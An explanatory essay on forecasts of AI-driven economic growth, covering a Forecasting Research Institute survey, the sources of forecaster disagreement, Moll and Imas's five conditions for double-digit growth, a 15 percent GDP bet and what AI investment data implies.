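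| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| US public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

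The median in the last column is 4 percent for economists and AI experts together. The typical economist's 80 percent range around the 3.5 percent figure was wide, from 1 to 7 percent, but even its top is far below 30 percent.

Economists expected rapid progress to change who works and who gets the money more than it changes growth:

| Economists' median forecast | Recent figure | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
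|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6 percent | 58.3 percent | 55 percent |
| Workers' share of business output | 55.5 percent | 50 percent | 45 percent |
| Wealth held by the richest 10 percent | 71.2 percent | 75 percent | 80 percent |
| Median household income, in 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the first row under rapid progress, about 10 million people, to AI. They calculate that rapid progress would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has a larger gain by 2030, with almost no contribution from robots.

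### What the forecasters disagree about

Two people can expect different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will progress or about its effects. Karger and colleagues illustrate the first case with two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are 4.4 and about 2.8 percent, and the gap comes mainly from the different probabilities.

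The real answers followed the opposite pattern. Karger and colleagues broke down the total variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread:

| Source of the spread | Economists, 2025–29 | Economists, 2045–49 | AI experts, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty | 83.6 percent | 80.3 percent | 68.4 percent |
| Disagreement about AI's economic effects | 16.1 percent | 19.4 percent | 31.1 percent |
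| Disagreement about how fast AI will improve | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.4 percent |

Most of the spread in growth forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, since each thought a wide range of growth rates was possible. The rest comes from disagreement between forecasters, in which differences over AI's economic effects were more than 50 times as important as differences over AI progress.

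The last row is tiny partly because economists thought AI progress would make little difference to growth. Their answers for 2045–49 imply that rapid progress adds only about 1.4 percentage points more than slower progress, so disagreement about how likely it is can't make their growth forecasts differ much. The variance from this disagreement rises with the square of the effect. If economists had expected rapid progress to add about 12 points on average, their different probabilities would have mattered as much as their different views of its effects.

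Cunningham's explanation could therefore be right about people who accept growth models with transformative AI. Their forecasts depend almost entirely on whether they expect such AI to arrive. But the survey shows that most economists don't accept those models' results for AI that surpasses people at most tasks. One possible reason, according to Coey, is that economists take weak links much more seriously than AI researchers do.

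AI experts disagreed among themselves even more than economists did. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, the middle half of economists forecast growth of 3 to 4.5 percent for 2045–49, while the middle half of AI experts forecast 3.1 to 10 percent. A quarter of the AI experts therefore expected growth of at least 10 percent, while most economists given the same description expected less than 5 percent.

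In February 2026, a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but expected growth in 2045–49 of 4 percent if it happened, only slightly above the main survey's 3.5 percent. This suggests that economists can become much more optimistic about AI without becoming much more optimistic about growth, though the panels contained different people, so the comparison doesn't show anyone changing their mind.

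### Did respondents accept the scenario?

Economists most often attributed their low growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. Some thought that very rapid progress might reduce growth by causing unrest or war, or by driving large numbers of people out of the workforce.

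A respondent could accept the rapid scenario and still give any of these reasons. Karger and colleagues had told all respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

Other answers are harder to reconcile with the scenario. Information, finance, and professional and business services employ about 20 percent of the US labour force. Economists expected that share to be about the same in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, although AI would by then have outperformed every paralegal and freelance programmer for 20 years. For that to happen, firms would have to keep people in work that AI does better, or create new office jobs about as fast as the old ones disappeared. Some respondents may have imagined a weaker AI. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey displayed past growth rates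 prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

Respondents who departed from the scenario description usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the scenarios broadly the same way. But a forecaster who pictures worse robots is picturing a different AI, and physical work would then limit growth. Some of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues attribute to economics is therefore probably about AI.

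The description also sets only a minimum standard for cost, so two people could accept it and still imagine very different machines. Replacing a human lawyer with an AI saves nothing if the AI costs as much, but saves 99% if it costs a hundredth as much.

Finally, the survey did not ask about the years that matter most, those just after AI gains its new abilities. The first forecast period, 2025–29, ends a year before the date by which this happens, and the second begins 14 years after it. Someone who expected explosive growth in the 2030s and normal growth afterwards could have given low figures for both periods. The survey could not have detected this view, though the economists' comments about slow adoption make it unlikely that many of them held it.

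### Paying people to understand each other

Economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the review of objections to explosive growth, debated in *The Great Inflection?* (2023) what would happen if AI could do most of the cognitive work that people do. Clancy wrote in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* that he ended up thinking growth of 20 percent a year unlikely, while Besiroglu thought it likely if AI could do every kind of mental work. To the objection that such growth has no precedent, Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated before and that some poorer countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Those countries were copying existing technology, so they show that an economy can grow that fast, but not that it can do so at the technological frontier.

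Three years later, the sceptic in that debate returned to it in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The article describes two attempts by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran Karger and colleagues' survey, to bring the two sides closer together. In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. The two groups then read each other's arguments and could win prizes for predicting each other's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent, so the experts' median went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

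The institute then recruited 22 people with opposing views about AI for a more intensive exercise. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

These exercises can't settle whether Cunningham or Karger and colleagues are right, because the tournament's question did not specify what AI would be able to do. But they make it less likely that the disagreement is just a misunderstanding. *Asterisk*'s author suggests that the arguments are too weak to change anyone's mind. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces ordinary growth under some assumptions and infinite growth under others, so readers can use it to support either view. People then fall back on beliefs about how quickly the world changes, which they formed over a lifetime and mostly without thinking about AI. This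 would explain why economists who expect impressive AI still forecast growth close to the historical average.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

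They are responding largely to people at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and the researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. In October 2026, co-founder Jack Clark said US output could rise from about $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Co-Founder Claims AI Could Add Trillions To U.S. GDP* (2026). That is growth of about 10 percent a year, close to the pace in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

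Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. If people will be twice as rich in 15 years, growth will average 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This shows how large a change double-digit growth would be, but it isn't evidence against it, because our sense of what is plausible comes from an economy in which people do most of the work.

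They agree that a textbook model can produce double-digit growth once machines replace labour, but argue that five conditions would all have to hold for this to happen in practice.

**Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.** Moll and Imas expect "long and variable lags". The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected a slow spread. They thought that even with rapid progress, generative AI would assist with only 24 percent of working hours by 2030 and 62 percent by 2050.

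People who expect explosive growth can reply that AI able to do a whole job requires less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. Factory owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an AI accountant could use the same email, software and files as the person it replaces. Firms that were slow to adopt AI would also lose customers to new ones that used it from the start. The argument is persuasive for office work that people can do remotely, but less so for hospitals or building sites, where the work is physical and regulators decide who may do it.

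**Rapid GDP growth from AI requires people to keep spending a large share of their money on what AI makes cheap.** Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. If automated products account for half of spending and their output grows by 40 percent a year, they add 20 percentage points to GDP growth. If their share falls to 10 percent, the same output growth adds only 4 points.

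Moll and Imas list several things that could absorb the spending instead. One is messy jobs that AI can't completely take over. Disagreement about these jobs is about what AI can do, because machines able to do all human work could do them too. Another is "relational" goods, where customers want a person, such as a live concert or a favourite teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this preference would prevent explosive growth. Indulging it would become very expensive if the human version cost hundreds of times as much as the alternative, and displaced workers could move into these services and expand them. But that expansion would end once everyone who wanted such work had it, so whether the condition holds depends on how much of their income people would still spend on human company and attention.

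Scarce physical inputs, such as land, energy and minerals, could also take a growing share of spending. In the long run, robots could ease this scarcity by building power stations and opening mines, but Moll and Imas are writing about the next 10 to 15 years. Many robots would have to be built first, and new mines and power stations take years to plan and build.

If wages fall and the owners of machines save most of their income, firms might struggle to sell what they produce. The standard reply is that saving pays for investment, which is also spending, but this requires firms to want to invest that much. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and the owners consume $44 of it, as they would at the saving rate in Korinek and Suh's model. If firms spend the other $56 on new machines, all the output is sold. If they want only $40 of new machines, $16 of output has no buyer and firms will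 cut production.

Fast growth therefore requires firms to keep expecting fast growth, or governments and central banks to make up the shortfall in demand. In 2026, Imas discussed the possibility of a collapse in demand with Philip Trammell (Korinek's co-author) and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, under the heading "Why demand collapse is unlikely". A permanent collapse seems unlikely because governments can give people money to spend, but a temporary one could still interrupt an expansion that has to happen within 15 years.

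**AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value.** The damage would have to be extraordinary to reduce growth from 30 percent to 10 by itself. Attacks would have to destroy about 15 percent of output in the first year and a further 15 percent every year after that. AI can also find and repair the flaws that attackers use. The greater danger may be that a few serious attacks make hospitals, banks and power companies reluctant to give AI control of anything important, which would slow adoption.

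**AI has to automate research and so make technology improve explosively.** This condition is the least clearly necessary. Trammell and Korinek found that machines building more machines could speed up growth dramatically without it. But those machines would have to produce far more per dollar than today's capital does, and research by AI is the most obvious way to achieve that within 15 years. Moll and Imas are therefore probably right that a forecast of double-digit growth this soon relies on this condition.

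Each of the five conditions can hold in part. If automation reaches half the economy or research speeds up only moderately, growth will be lower than the models project but may still be well above 2 percent. Moll and Imas's own baseline is more than double the recent rate, so they must expect the conditions to be partly met.

They also ask why people at AI companies expect so much more. Their main explanation is that these people see AI transform their own work and assume the rest of the economy will follow. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models. Economists could make a similar mistake by extrapolating from two centuries in which growth in rich countries hardly changed.

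### A bet on 15 percent growth

Moll has bet money on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives the terms, which the bettors agreed to on 15 and 16 August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a recovery from a deep recession would not be enough.

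| Side | Bettors and stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | $60,000 |
| No fast growth | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 | $240,000 |

At these odds, the fast-growth side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, and the other side profits if it is below. The bettors may therefore disagree less than the word "explosive" suggests, since one side could put the chance at 25 percent and the other at 15. But MacAskill and his partners may need a probability well above 20 percent to find the bet attractive, because $240,000 would matter less to them in an economy that had just grown so fast.

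A chance near 20 percent would fit Potlogea and Ho's view that it is hard to justify high confidence either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain. It is also remarkably high by earlier standards. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 25 percent chance to a similar event for the world economy, but that event could happen any time until 2100.

The bet is a poor test of Moll and Imas's baseline, because Moll would win even if the economy grew by 14 percent every year. It also can't show whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics. If AI stops improving in 2027, Moll will win, but the result won't show what more capable AI would have done. To separate the two disagreements, a bet would have to pay out only if AI first passed an agreed test of its abilities.

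### What companies are investing

Companies bet large sums on AI when they build data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, use investment data as evidence about AI's economic future. These data have an advantage over surveys because a company that is wrong loses money, but they reflect expectations about profits rather than GDP.

Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $448 billion in 2025. If these companies kept investing at that rate, all of it went to AI, and the equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, as chips do, their equipment would eventually be worth about $1.5 trillion. To cover that loss and earn a 10 percent return, it would have to bring in about $600 billion a year after running costs, or 2 percent of US GDP. Investors could expect that much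 from AI tools alone, so they could support this spending without believing in explosive growth.

Investors who expected very rapid growth might still spend far less than the planner in Epoch AI's model, because the planner considers gains to the whole economy while a company considers its own profits. A company could expect growth of 30 percent a year and still invest cautiously if it thought competitors would drive down the price of AI or governments would tax most of the profits.
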